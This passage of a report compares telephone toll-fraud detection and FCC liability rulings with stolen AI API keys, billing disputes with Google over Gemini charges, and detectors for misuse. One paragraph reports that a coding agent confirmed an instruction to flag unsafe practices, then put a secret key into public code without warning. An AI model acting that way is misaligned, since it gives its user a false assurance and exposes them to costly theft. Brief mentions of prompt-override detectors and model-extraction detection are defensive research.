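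The system scores a call by comparing how likely it is for this customer with how likely it is for a fraudster. Suppose 1 percent of the customer's calls go abroad and 20 percent are at night, compared with 50 percent and 40 percent of fraudulent calls. If the two features are independent, a fraudulent call is 50 × 2 = 100 times as likely as one of the customer's to be both abroad and at night. The system takes the logarithm of this ratio so that it can add up the evidence from each feature, and looks for accounts with several high scores.

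Calls with high fraud scores don't update the signature, because otherwise the thief's habits would soon count as the customer's. Slightly suspicious calls update it only some of the time. A thief could probably still shift the signature by increasing use very slowly.

An account that a fraudster opens under a false name has no period of honest use to learn from. Cahill and colleagues use the account's first call or two to choose a starting signature from those of existing honest customers. AI accounts that resellers open to collect bonus credits present the same problem, since the abuse starts on the first day.

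### Recognizing a fraudster who comes back

After a carrier closed a fraudster's line, the fraudster could sign up again with a new name and address, but usually kept calling the same people. In *Communities of Interest*, Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky used this pattern at AT&T. For each telephone number, they listed the nine numbers it called most and the nine that called it most, which was enough for most homes, and gave more weight to recent calls.

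AT&T used the lists in two ways. A week after a new account opened, a program counted how many numbers in its calling network AT&T had already labelled as fraudulent. Among 105 of these accounts that investigators examined, those with more fraudulent numbers in their networks were more likely to be fraudulent. The program also compared the lists of new accounts with those of about 1,000 accounts that AT&T had recently closed for fraud. With tens of thousands of new accounts a day, this took tens of millions of comparisons. The program gave more weight to shared numbers that few other people called, because unrelated accounts often call the same well-known customer service line.

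Becker and colleagues describe how the networks exposed owners of adult chat lines who posed as flower shops or candy stores to get toll-free numbers, left the bill unpaid, and started again under another name. Their customers soon called the new number, which led AT&T to it. The statisticians say matching "drastically improved" the amount of fraud they caught, but give no figures.

### A detector for international revenue share fraud

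A carrier can also use fraudsters' preparations to detect fraud. Sahin and Francillon collected 206,000 records of test calls and the test numbers advertised for international revenue share fraud, and used both to judge whether a call was fraudulent before it connected. Their program considered how close the dialled number was to a known test number, how many test numbers and test calls involved the destination country, whether the number had a valid length, the hour of the call, and the time since the line's last international call.

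To test it, they obtained records of 689,015 international calls from a small European carrier's customers in late 2014. Nobody had marked which calls were fraudulent. The researchers found 12 of their test numbers in the records, and these led them to four frauds, which the carrier confirmed. Three involved PBXs and one involved a stolen SIM card. The four frauds accounted for 3,084 calls.

In the main test, with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest calls, the program classified 98 percent of calls correctly. It caught 96.4 percent of the fraudulent calls and flagged 0.28 percent of the honest ones. A simpler method, which flags any number that matches a test number in all but the last two digits, caught 63 percent of the fraudulent calls. Ignoring the last four digits raised that to 82 percent but flagged almost 6 percent of honest calls.

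The 98 percent figure is optimistic because the training and test data both included calls from the same four frauds. Sahin and Francillon also trained the program on three frauds and tested it on the fourth. It caught all 110 calls in one of the PBX frauds but only 308 of the 539 calls from the stolen SIM card. Neither test produced a false alarm. Missing 43 percent of a fraud's calls may matter little in practice, because one early alarm is enough for a carrier to shut off the line.

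The test used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest calls, but only about one in 220 of the carrier's calls was known to be fraudulent. At the same error rates, the program would flag about 2,970 fraudulent calls and 1,900 honest ones in the full records, so almost four in ten flagged calls would be honest.

Sahin and Francillon warn that fraudsters could avoid detection by spreading their calls over a longer period. Fraudsters in their data already divided calls among at least 40 numbers in each case, and the calls lasted ten minutes on average. Spreading the calls over more time would make the line's recent history a weaker clue, but it would also slow the fraudsters' earnings.

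### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is rare, so even a good detector raises more false alarms than true ones. Suppose thieves are using 100 of an AI provider's 1,000,000 accounts. A detector that catches 90 percent of the thefts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest accounts would flag 90 stolen accounts and about 1,000 honest ones.

- True alarms: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,900 = about 1,000
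- Share of alarms that are true: 90 / 1,090 = about 8 percent

Catching all 100 thefts would raise the share of alarms that are real thefts only to 9 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent instead would raise it to 47 percent. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes the same argument about systems that detect computer break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

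This problem often doesn't show up in tests because they include too much fraud. Cahill and colleagues consider 4 to 6 percent of accounts a year a realistic level of telephone fraud, while a fifth of the days in Fawcett and Provost's test contained fraud. Cahill and colleagues also note that carriers judge a detector by the cases their staff investigate. If 12 of 20 investigated customers are honest, the carrier considers the false alarm rate to be 60 percent, even if the detector flags only 0.01 percent of all honest accounts.

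The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to them. Checking 1,000 of them at $5 each costs $5,000, far less than a theft that can cost $100,000 a day. But if the provider automatically shuts off every flagged account, it cuts off 1,000 honest customers to stop 90 thieves. For this reason, AT&T had people make the decision. The same calls could be fraud for one customer and normal for another, and an analyst could telephone the customer and ask. But analysts who see eleven false alarms for every true one may stop checking carefully, and METR's staff, who were used to spurious warnings, overlooked real ones.

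Detecting fraud is easier for the owner of a single account than for the provider. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent a day, the owner would get a false alarm about once every three years and could settle it by asking colleagues whether anyone had started a large job.

### Signs of stolen AI access

Most of the carriers' signals have a counterpart in AI use, but each also has an innocent explanation.

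| Telephone signal | AI counterpart | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to a new country | Requests to a model the account has never used | The provider has just released it |
| Calls at night | Requests outside the usual hours | An agent is working overnight |
| Calls from two distant cities | One key in use from two regions | The owner's program runs in several data centers |
| A jump in minutes | A jump in tokens or spending | A large one-off job |
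| Many calls of the same length | A new mix of input and output tokens | The owner has changed the program |
| A quiet line starts calling abroad | An idle key starts sending requests | Somebody has returned to an old project |

Activity on a previously idle key is probably the best signal of fraud, because any use is a change. Fawcett and Provost likewise found that profiles work well for people who rarely call.

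Fraud is much harder to detect on busy accounts, as METR found. Suppose a shop spends $500 a day on AI, with a standard deviation of $100, and a research group spends $50,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $20,000. A thief who uses $28,600 a day, as METR's did, would push the shop's spending 286 standard deviations above normal but the research group's only 1.4. Legitimate AI use comes in bursts of this size more often than legitimate telephone use did, because one person can start a thousand agents but can make only one call at a time.

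AI providers also lack the carriers' most useful clue, which is the call's destination. In Sahin and Francillon's detector, features of the destination country mattered most and the line's call history mattered least. Revenue share fraud has to reach a number that pays, but a thief's AI requests go to the same model as a legitimate customer's. A provider can check the internet address a request comes from, but thieves can rent new ones.

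Security companies already sell detectors for unusual AI use. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* describes an alert for a sudden spike in requests to a model. The detector learns from 30 days of normal use and checks ten minutes at a time. A thief who spends $100,000 a day spends about $700 in ten minutes and about $4,200 in an hour, so the short window limits losses if somebody responds quickly. The company rates the alert as low or medium severity, so analysts may not get to it quickly, and suppresses repeats for five days. The page gives no error rates.

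No public study appears to measure how often any detector catches stolen AI keys or flags honest customers. Fawcett and Provost made a similar complaint in 1997, when carriers and vendors kept their results secret to avoid helping fraudsters or competitors.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which people copy a model by collecting its answers. A single question can look ordinary, so the detector compares a whole window of requests, possibly from several users, with normal traffic. It needs no examples of attacks to learn from. Fawcett and Provost also examined whole days of phone calls because they had concluded that single calls were too variable to judge.

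*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tests detectors for malicious prompts, such as those that try to override a chatbot's instructions. In one comparison, a better threshold raised the share of attacks caught from 64 to 87 percent, with slightly more false alarms. But a thief with a valid key can send ordinary prompts, so these figures are little help in judging how well theft can be detected.

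### Filters for off-topic questions

A shop that runs a chatbot has an advantage over a telephone carrier in detecting misuse because it knows what visitors are supposed to ask about. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a filter that reads a chatbot's instructions together with a visitor's question and estimates whether the question is off-topic.

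New chatbots have no real user questions on which to train a filter, so the researchers had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of instructions and questions, and trained small models on some of them. They tested the filters on about 17,000 other pairs, about half of which had off-topic questions. Precision is the share of flagged questions that were off-topic, and recall is the share of off-topic questions that the filter caught.

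| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best trained filter | 99% | 99% |
| Asking GPT-4o mini to classify the question | 95% | 99% |
| Telling GPT-4o to refuse off-topic questions | 94% | 97% |
| Measuring similarity between instructions and question | 97% | 42% |

The trained filter took about 0.03 seconds per question on an old graphics card, so a million questions would take less than nine hours.

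The filter would look less impressive if fewer questions were off-topic. Precision and recall of 99 percent on a balanced test mean that it wrongly flags about 1 percent of relevant questions. If a company has a million chats a month and 5 percent are off-topic, the share that several security specialists guessed, the filter would stop 49,500 off-topic chats but also turn away 9,500 real customers. At the prices in the earlier example, it would save just under $4,000, or about 42 cents for each customer it wrongly refused. Most shops would probably rather pay to answer the off-topic questions than lose those customers. A company could instead use the filter to switch suspicious chats to a cheaper model, so that a mistake does less harm.

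Real questions are also likely to be harder than invented ones. On an outside collection of harmless prompts and attempts to get around safety rules, the same filter had a precision of 76 percent and a recall of 68 percent. That test doesn't measure detection of off-topic questions well, though, because the researchers paired the prompts with random instructions, which would make many of the harmless prompts off-topic too. They acknowledge that their data was mostly English and that longer conversations add difficulties. Someone who wants free code could also disguise the request as a question about an order.

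### Accounts that look normal one at a time

Some people avoid detection by splitting their use among many accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn the free access in AI companies' websites and apps into a service that other programs can use. One project, Chipotlai Max, connects coding programs to Chipotle's support chatbot, although Chipotle has said that its bot uses no generative AI.

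The projects offered 1,588 routes to 64 AI services. On 83 percent of these routes, the software sent requests directly to the AI service in the format that the service's own website or app uses, so the requests may be hard to tell from a normal visitor's. On 19 percent, it could choose among or rotate through several accounts to keep each one under its limit. Hou and colleagues studied the projects' code, so their figures do not show how much traffic the projects send or how much of it the providers catch.

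Profiling each account won't reveal rotation between accounts, but comparing accounts might, as it did for AT&T's returning fraudsters. AI requests have no called number to compare, so providers could instead look for accounts that share a payment card, device or internet address. The text of the requests may also reveal rotation. Half of the routes rebuilt the prompt or the conversation history before sending it on, so if a conversation moves between accounts, the same private text may appear in both. A provider could store a hash of each conversation and look for matches. It would have to ignore the standard instructions that popular programs send with every request, because thousands of unrelated customers share them.

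### Reading the prompts

Call records are sensitive enough that Sahin and Francillon had to sign a confidentiality agreement and run their experiments on the carrier's own computers. They could not remove the phone numbers because the detector needed them. Prompts can be even more sensitive, because a prompt may contain a customer's diagnosis, while a call record shows only that the customer telephoned a clinic.

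A provider can detect most of the signals in the table above without reading prompts. The model, hour, region and number of tokens are enough, and the provider needs much of that information for billing anyway. Judging the topic does require the text. *Living Off the LLM* (2025), which discusses attackers who misuse language models, recommends logging prompts and responses with user IDs and times, and raising alerts for unusual hours, unusual volumes and excessive requests for code. Such logs would help an investigator, but they would also be valuable to a thief who broke into the system storing them.

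False alarms make the privacy problem worse. If staff at the provider in the example read the prompts behind all 1,090 alarms, they would read the prompts of about 1,000 honest customers to confirm 90 thefts. The provider could instead ask the account's owner about the requests, as AT&T did when it telephoned the real estate agency in Georgia.

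## Who pays for unauthorized use?

When AT&T telephoned the Georgia real estate agency, it learned that the calls were fraudulent. The callers were strangers who would never be billed, so the carrier or the customer had to bear the loss. The FCC decided several such disputes between 1993 and 2001, and AI providers and their customers are now repeating many of the arguments.

### Two rulings a day apart

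American long-distance carriers served customers under tariffs, the published prices and terms they filed with the FCC. A carrier had to charge the filed price for any service a customer had ordered, so disputes over fraud depended on the tariff's wording and on who counted as a customer.

AT&T's tariff made customers responsible for calls that originated at their numbers. Strangers had used Chartways' PBX to call Pakistan, and Chartways complained that it was unreasonable to charge it for those calls. In August 1993 the FCC rejected the complaint because the tariff had no exception for unauthorized calls. Chartways had conceded that it could have restricted its PBX at any time, and it had done nothing to detect or prevent misuse. The FCC found no sign that AT&T had been negligent.

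Chartways also objected that AT&T treated calling card customers better, since they owed at most $50 when a stranger used their card. The FCC replied that federal law set that limit, so AT&T was not discriminating.

A day earlier, the FCC had ruled the other way for United Artists, which owned payphones. Strangers had used the phones to make or accept long-distance calls, and AT&T billed United Artists for them. But United Artists had told its local telephone company that the lines should have no long-distance carrier. It had also ordered two screening services that warned operators about billing restrictions on the lines, and it regularly reported suspicious calls. The FCC concluded that United Artists had never ordered AT&T's service and owed nothing.

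These precautions mattered because a phone owner could become a customer without intending to. The FCC said it could reasonably have treated United Artists as having ordered the service if the company had set up its phones so that anyone could charge calls to its lines and had done nothing to control them.

The FCC later attributed the two results to who was responsible for detecting and preventing the fraud. That leaves careful PBX owners unprotected. United Artists avoided liability because it wanted no service from AT&T, but a business with a PBX wants to make long-distance calls, so it is a customer no matter what precautions it takes. Perkin-Elmer, an instrument maker that lost $250,000 despite adding access codes, said AT&T had promised it a credit and then took two years to finish investigating.

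### Who could have stopped it most cheaply?

These cases reflected a disagreement about incentives. Thieves rarely pay, so the liability rule determines which honest party has a reason to spend money on prevention. Many legal scholars argue that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whom they call the cheapest cost avoider.

In its 1993 proposal, the FCC asked whether to divide losses according to who was in the best position to "avoid, detect, warn of, or control the fraud." The question came from Pacific Mutual Life Insurance's petition to strike down AT&T's clause and split the cost of PBX fraud among owners, carriers and equipment suppliers. A federal court had already ruled for AT&T in its case against Pacific Mutual.

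The FCC tentatively concluded that carriers had a duty to warn customers about toll fraud, for example with a notice in the bill, and that a tariff without such a duty was unreasonable. It reasoned that customers who don't know they are liable won't protect themselves, and that carriers that lose nothing to fraud won't invest in preventing it. It also proposed that manufacturers print warnings on equipment packaging and explain the danger of default codes.

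The customers' best argument was that the carrier could see the traffic. A PBX owner might see one strange bill a month, while AT&T could watch calls from thousands of customers as they happened. An association of securities firms drafted a rule based on this argument. Carriers would sell monitoring at cost. A carrier would be responsible if it failed to tell a customer within 30 minutes that calls had crossed a preset limit, or failed to restrict service when asked. Customers would be responsible if they declined the monitoring or ignored a warning. ARINC, the airlines' communications company, went further and asked that carriers forgive the charges for at least the first two billing cycles in which fraud appeared.

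The carriers replied that the owner controlled the equipment. The owner had bought the PBX, switched on remote access and could switch it off again. The carrier Allnet pointed out that only the owner could know whether an outgoing call had come in over another line. Another, LiTel, said that carriers couldn't tell fraudulent PBX calls from legitimate ones and would face enormous losses if they had to refund the fraudulent ones. AT&T argued that the proposed rules would lead to more fraud by removing the owners' incentive to secure their systems, and others added that ordinary customers would end up paying for it.

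Allnet also said that if long-distance carriers had to forgive charges for fraudulent calls, local companies should give up the fees they collected for connecting those calls. It wanted the right to refuse high-risk customers, too.

Both sides were partly right. The owner had the most influence over whether a stranger got in, and the carrier over how long the stranger went unnoticed. Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves get into one PBX in a hundred each year and run up $50,000 in charges on each. An owner can halve the chance of a break-in by spending $30 a year on better codes, and the carrier can stop each theft at $10,000 by spending $20 a year per customer on monitoring.

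| Who acts | Prevention cost per customer | Expected fraud per customer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Owner only | $30 | $250 | $280 |
| Carrier only | $20 | $100 | $120 |
| Both | $50 | $50 | $100 |

If the owner pays for all fraud, it buys better codes, but the carrier has no reason to monitor, and the total is $280. If the carrier refunds everything, it monitors, but the owner doesn't buy better codes, and the total is $120. The total is also $120 if they split each loss equally, because better codes would cost the owner $30 and save it only $25. The total falls to $100 if the owner pays for the first $10,000 and the carrier pays for anything after the point where it should have raised the alarm, since each then pays for what it could have prevented.

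The ranking of these rules depends on the figures. If monitoring cost $500 per customer, making the owner pay would be best. An owner who pays for everything could also hire the carrier to monitor the line for a little over $20, which would bring the total down to $100 without any new rule. AT&T, MCI and Sprint were selling such services in 1993. But an owner will only buy one after learning about the risk, so even people who thought owners should pay took the idea of a duty to warn seriously.

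### Payphones in Florida and New York

Some rules gave customers a clear way out of liability. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Notice of Adoption of Rule Amendments* (1993) contains one that took effect on February 3 of that year. It protected payphone owners who bought call screening from their local telephone company:

1. If the owner had ordered screening of outgoing calls, no carrier could collect from the owner for calls that somebody placed through an operator or a long-distance access code.
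2. If the owner had ordered screening of incoming calls, no carrier could collect for collect calls or calls billed to the line from a third number.
3. The owner had to report the fraudulent charges in writing by the date the bill was due. The carrier then had to remove them and could not cut off the line over them.
4. The local company absorbed the loss if its screening had failed, and the long-distance company absorbed it if it had failed to check the call against the local company's database.

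The rule depended on whether the owner had the screening, so no one had to argue about how careful the owner had been. When the screening or the checks failed, the companies that ran them paid.

Florida asked the FCC to apply the same approach nationally. It argued that foreign carriers had little reason to check whether a payphone accepted collect calls, because AT&T would bill the payphone's owner either way. It said they would start checking if AT&T had to refuse to pay them. Opponents said that dividing up a loss afterwards does not prevent fraud. They also predicted that a guarantee would make screening expensive, so fewer owners would buy it and fraud would increase. The FCC liked the idea but wanted to know how the rule had worked in practice, and the rule had been in force for less than a year.

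A New York case shows how complicated the division of losses can become without such a rule. In the second half of 1992, strangers made international calls from payphones that belonged to Ascom Communications, and the long-distance carrier Sprint wanted $818,865.70 for them. Ascom had paid the local company, New York Telephone, to block such calls. The block failed on some switches because of a programming mistake. The FCC's *Ascom Communications, Inc. v. Sprint Communications Company, L.P* (2000) divided the loss phone by phone:

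- Ascom owed Sprint for calls from phones whose numbers it had sent to Sprint under their contract, because that counted as ordering service. Only 110 of the 352 phones were on the lists.
- Ascom owed nothing for the other 242 phones. It had taken precautions much like those of United Artists.
- New York Telephone had to compensate Ascom for charges from phones with the blocking service. Ascom could prove that it had paid for this on 310 of the 352.

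Ascom calculated that it owed Sprint at most $245,764.84, but records for August 1992 were missing, so the FCC left the exact amount open. If phones without blocking were as common on Sprint's lists as elsewhere, Ascom would have owed about 12 percent of that amount, or roughly $29,000.

New York Telephone's tariff protected it from paying damages except for willful misconduct. The FCC found willful misconduct because the company knew that the protection was broken and left its customer, Ascom, unaware. The company discovered the programming mistake in July 1992 and knew by August that Ascom was suffering fraud because of it, but did not explain the problem to Ascom until October 13. In September its staff had told Ascom to take the matter up with the long-distance carrier. A second fault, which gave callers an extra dial tone, also contributed, but the FCC did not hold the company liable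 for that one because it had promptly tried to fix it.

### Gerri Murphy Realty and AT&T's plans

The Georgia agency made nearly every argument customers had been making since 1991. It said AT&T should spread fraud losses over all its customers. It also said it did not control the equipment, because the calls had gone through a switching service from BellSouth, the local phone company. The FCC answered that the agency had arranged for that service without consulting AT&T, and that BellSouth sold options for restricting outgoing calls.

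The agency then quoted the FCC's 1993 proposal on the duty to warn. The FCC replied that it had never adopted a rule on the issue and had held in a 1996 case, Directel, that AT&T had no such duty. AT&T did not even have to tell customers about the plans it sold to limit their liability, though the FCC agreed that the information would have been useful.

Those plans, called NetProtect, helped persuade the FCC that the tariff was fair:

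| Plan | Most the customer owed for fraud before AT&T's warning | If the customer noticed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic (automatic) | $25,000 | Half off |
| Plus | $2,000 | Half off |
| Premium | $0, up to two hours after the warning | Nothing to reduce |

NetProtect came close to the rule that did best in the example above. AT&T bore most of a large loss until it warned the customer, so it had a reason to monitor, and the discount rewarded customers who watched their own lines. The plan also worked as a kind of insurance. Carriers may have offered such plans because of Pacific Mutual's petition and the FCC's proposal, or simply because customers wanted them. Nobody seems to have measured whether customers on the more generous plans became careless, as the carriers had predicted.

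The agency was on the basic plan but still lost its dispute over a $90,270.89 bill. The $25,000 cap applied only to calls made before AT&T's warning, and the unauthorized calls continued for several days afterwards. The FCC didn't say how much of the bill came before the warning. If AT&T had applied its own cap before it sued, more than $65,000 must have come after the warning.

After the warning, the risk passed to an estate agency that was trying to work out with a technician which system the strangers were using. AT&T said the agency at first refused to let it block the affected area codes, and that the calls stopped when AT&T blocked the codes without permission. By that account, AT&T could have ended the fraud on the first day, at the risk of blocking calls the agency wanted. The agency said the calls stopped only after it followed AT&T's advice to shut down its 800 number to callers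 outside Alaska and Guam.

The agency also accused AT&T of negligence. Like New York Telephone, AT&T had a clause that limited its liability to willful misconduct, and the agency had not challenged the clause. AT&T had called promptly and offered advice, so the FCC found nothing close to misconduct.

### What AI customers agree to

AI providers don't file tariffs, so the contract decides who pays unless a court or a consumer law overrides it. Under the OpenAI services agreement, a business customer "is responsible for all activities that occur under its Account" and must promptly notify OpenAI of unauthorized access. OpenAI's terms for American government buyers, approved on April 30 (OpenAI, 2026), include the same clause. The clause works much like AT&T's tariff, except that responsibility is tied to the account instead of the originating number.

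ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an outside summary, says that fees are non-refundable by default, that disputes go to binding arbitration, and that a customer can recover at most what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. A customer who usually pays $180 a month could therefore recover at most about $2,160, or more if paying the disputed bill counted toward the limit.

Arbitration can also keep customers from learning from earlier disputes, because arbitrators usually decide in private. Chartways and United Artists complained to a public regulator, so other customers could read the decisions and learn which precautions mattered. No court or regulator appears to have ruled yet on who pays for stolen AI use.

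The contracts give providers more freedom than AT&T had under its tariff. AT&T told the FCC that it forgave disputed charges only when the fraud was its own fault or a compromise would bring in the most money. An AI provider can forgive any bill it likes, so it can help a customer in trouble, but it can also treat two customers with the same problem differently.

### The $82,314 bill

On February 11 and 12, 2026, someone used a stolen Google Cloud key to run up $82,314.44 in charges, mostly for Google's Gemini 3 Pro text and image models. The account belonged to three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month. One of them described the incident on Reddit, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*, which follows a report by The Register.

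Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that Google held customers responsible for securing their own credentials under its "Shared Responsibility Model". Google had not offered to reduce the bill at that point, and the developers feared that paying even a third of it could bankrupt them. They had deleted their keys, switched off the Gemini service, added a second login step and complained to the FBI. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* also describes the developers' company as facing bankruptcy if Google did not relent.

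The developer made the same argument that PBX owners had made to the FCC. The developer wrote that a jump from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days was "obvious abuse" and that a provider should stop at such a point and ask. One of Maruccia's readers disagreed, saying that a prototype going live can cause a similar jump. Readers also argued about whether the developers had published the key by mistake; the developers disputed that they had.

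In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026), an article for The Register, Rod Danan, who runs a company that helps job applicants, describes seeing a charge of $3,000 and then another of $5,000 about five minutes later. The total reached $10,138, almost all for video and image models that the company had never used. Its monthly bill had never exceeded $50. Google told Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund. After the article appeared, Google reimbursed Danan and Isuru Fonseka, the other customer who had spoken on the record.

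Danan also believed that a spending cap protected the account. Johnson reports that Google could raise a $250 cap to as much as $100,000 without asking, once a customer had spent $1,000 in total and the account was more than a month old. Google said it would keep this policy. Under Florida's approach to payphones, a customer who had set a cap would not pay for charges above it, no matter why the cap failed.

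Several posts on Google's own developer forum describe similar disputes:

- A customer with a $6,909 bill got an explanation of Google's reasoning from its support staff. Usage that was not the result of a direct error by Google counted as "valid usage", even if the customer had not intended it. The customer, who wrote *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, said that a stranger had sent over a billion requests and that Google had rejected 99 percent of them.
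- In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer was still disputing the charges after two months. According to the thread, the key dated from 2018, had never been used in a live product and had gained access to Gemini automatically.
- The customer behind *Following up on closed billing bug thread* was charged $8,367.11 and said that Google had acknowledged a fault in its own system. By this account, support staff would credit no more than 90 percent, which left the customer with $837 to pay.

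These accounts give only the customers' side, and people who get their money back quickly have less reason to post. A reader of Maruccia's article said Google credited about $1,000 without argument after the reader left something running by mistake. The cases are weak evidence of how often Google refunds customers and no evidence of whether other providers are more generous, but they do show that Google can change its answer after a journalist contacts it.

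### Keys that gained a new power

Many of the Google cases began with a key that its owner had good reason to consider harmless. Google used to tell businesses to put their Google Maps key in the public code of their websites, where anyone could copy it. Joe Leon of the security company Truffle Security told Johnson that about three years ago Google began letting the same keys access its Gemini models. In February 2026, Truffle Security reported finding nearly 3,000 public keys that had silently gained this access. Google has since changed how the keys work.

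This is the customers' strongest case under the cheapest-avoider argument. Google could easily have left old keys out of the new service, whereas thousands of owners would each have had to discover a change nobody had told them about and then undo a step Google had advised. It resembles the Ascom case, in which New York Telephone knew that the customer's protection wasn't working. Truffle Security published its warning in February, before Danan's charges in March and a Brazilian tire shop's in June.

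The tire shop's case is less clear. Its owner had created an unrestricted Maps key in 2021 and later used Google's AI Studio to build a small internal program. AI Studio asked for permission to switch on Gemini, and the owner agreed. According to *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), AI Studio did not explain that this would let every unrestricted key in the project use Gemini. Strangers made over 600,000 requests with the old key. The owner's card was charged $7,500 within an hour, with $6,500 more pending. Google's email warning about unrestricted keys arrived afterward. The owner could have restricted the key at any point in five years, but only Google knew that this had become urgent.

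Responsibility is even harder to assign in the case of the physician whose medical app exposed a Gemini key. *Security post-mortem & suggestion* explains that the physician had told Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to point out unsafe practices, and that the agent had confirmed the instruction in writing. The agent then put the key into the app's public code without a warning. The physician accepted responsibility for publishing the app. A PBX owner in that position could have blamed the vendor for the equipment and disputed the bill with the carrier, but here Google both supplied the tool and charged for the stolen use. Automatically searching public code for keys would probably have cost Google less than the $6,700 that this one mistake cost the physician, and the same check would protect every other user.

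Some customers faced large bills despite reacting quickly or taking precautions. TechRadar's *$15K bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes a developer who cancelled a key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because the billing data lagged behind usage. Only the provider can shorten that delay. The article also mentions a Japanese company that lost about $128,000 although it had restricted access by IP address.

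### Are AI providers in a stronger position than AT&T was?

AT&T could argue that a refund would cost it money because long-distance carriers had to pay other companies for fraudulent calls. In the example of a hijacked PBX, the victim's carrier owed the next carrier 70 cents of each dollar. An AI company that runs its own models doesn't owe another company for stolen tokens. It loses the computing time, which costs it less than the list price if it normally makes a profit on its tokens. When computers are scarce, a thief's requests can also crowd out customers who would have paid. A company that resells another developer's models may still have to pay that developer for stolen tokens.

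Providers argue that more generous refunds would bring more false claims, and this argument deserves more weight than customers' complaints give it. Tokens are useful, so a dishonest customer could spend $80,000 on them, keep the output and report a theft. Investigators would have to compare the internet addresses, models and content of the disputed requests with those of the customer's usual ones. They have more evidence than a telephone carrier had, but a customer who plans the fraud can disguise it by renting a foreign server and choosing a model they don't normally use.

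A provider could also respond to liability by refusing risky customers, as Allnet wanted to. New accounts, small companies and people in countries with a lot of fraud would probably be the first to lose access or have to pay in advance.

### Google already pays for one kind of theft

Google insures some customers against theft of computing power, but not against theft of AI use. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* gives customers up to $1 million in credits per year if strangers mine cryptocurrency on their virtual machines (rented computers). Google pays only if it failed to detect the mining and notify the customer. It covers costs from the start of the attack until the notice, much as AT&T did with NetProtect.

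Peacock, the product manager who announced the program, wrote that one attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in a few days. Google told SecurityWeek that the offer "puts our skin in the game". Customers had made the same incentive argument to the FCC, and Google was now using it to sell a security service.

To qualify for a refund, customers must subscribe to a paid tier of Google's security service, follow its list of precautions and prove that they did. They must file a claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so a customer who learns about it from a monthly bill may be too late. Google excludes all its other services, so it does not refund stolen Gemini use. It pays refunds as credits that expire after a year.

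One reason to cover mining first is that it is easier to verify. Google forbids mining on its cloud, so it doesn't have to ask whether the customer wanted it, and mining programs have recognizable traits, while an unauthorized request to Gemini looks like an ordinary one. Still, an insurer's contract could specify a sudden rise in spending on a model the account has never used as a signal of abuse. Spending on the Mexican developers' account rose more than 450-fold.

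### One theft under four rules

The $82,314 theft shows how differently the possible rules would work. This comparison assumes that the charges built up evenly over 48 hours, at about $1,715 an hour, and that Google sent no warning. The reports don't confirm either assumption.

For the last rule in the table, suppose that a provider must warn the customer within 30 minutes of the account passing ten times its usual daily spending, or pay for any use after that deadline. The developers usually spent $6 a day, so the threshold is $60, which the thief would pass in about two minutes. The next 30 minutes would cost $857.

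| Rule | The developers pay | Google pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner pays all | $82,314 | $0 |
| Cap of $50, as for calling cards | $50 | $82,264 |
| Cap of $2,000, as in NetProtect Plus | $2,000 | $80,314 |
| Cap of $25,000, as in basic NetProtect | $25,000 | $57,314 |
| Shared fault, with a third on the owner | $27,438 | $54,876 |
| Provider pays after a missed warning | $917 | $81,397 |

If the key's owner pays the whole bill, the developers owe as much as they would normally spend in 38 years. This is a strong reason to guard a key, but once a bill is large enough to bankrupt the customer, a larger one adds no incentive. A company that fails pays only part of what it owes, so Google would still bear some of the loss. Making the owner pay everything also gives the provider the least reason to detect theft.

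A fixed cap on the customer's liability is the easiest rule to apply, because nobody has to find out how the thief got the key. The amount is hard to choose, because a $2,000 loss is almost a year's spending for these developers but trivial for a company that spends $50,000 a day. A cap of one or two months' usual spending would keep the loss in proportion for both, although customers would have little reason to guard a rarely used key.

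Dividing the charges according to fault is the fairest rule in principle, and the FCC seriously considered it in 1993. But someone would have to determine whether the developers had published their key, which is still in dispute, and then decide what percentage each side should pay. The developers' share could ruin them even if Google were mostly to blame, since they feared that paying a third of the bill would make them insolvent. For the many bills of $5,000 to $15,000, the investigation could cost more than the amount in dispute.

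The missed-warning rule puts almost all of this loss on Google because Google could see the spending rise and the developers apparently couldn't. If a warning had arrived on time, the same rule would have charged the developers about $4,350 if they took two hours to cancel the key, and the whole amount if they were away for the two days. The Georgia agency likewise owed for the calls made after AT&T's warning.

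A thirty-minute deadline was sensible for telephone calls but is slow for AI. In that time, the thief at the Brazilian tire shop could have cost the owner $3,750. Danan's charges rose by $5,000 in about five minutes, although some of that may have been earlier usage that the billing system recorded late. A provider can also easily satisfy a duty to warn with messages that nobody reads. In Google's mining program, an automatic entry in the customer's security software counts as notice and ends the coverage.

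The developers' suggestion avoids both problems. If an account's spending jumped far above its usual level, the provider would pause the account until the customer confirmed the charges. Some pauses would interrupt a legitimate launch, so customers could decline the protection and agree to pay the full bill if a thief got in. The securities firms proposed the same arrangement to the FCC in the early 1990s, under which customers who declined monitoring would bear their own losses.

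## What did carriers and regulators achieve by acting together?

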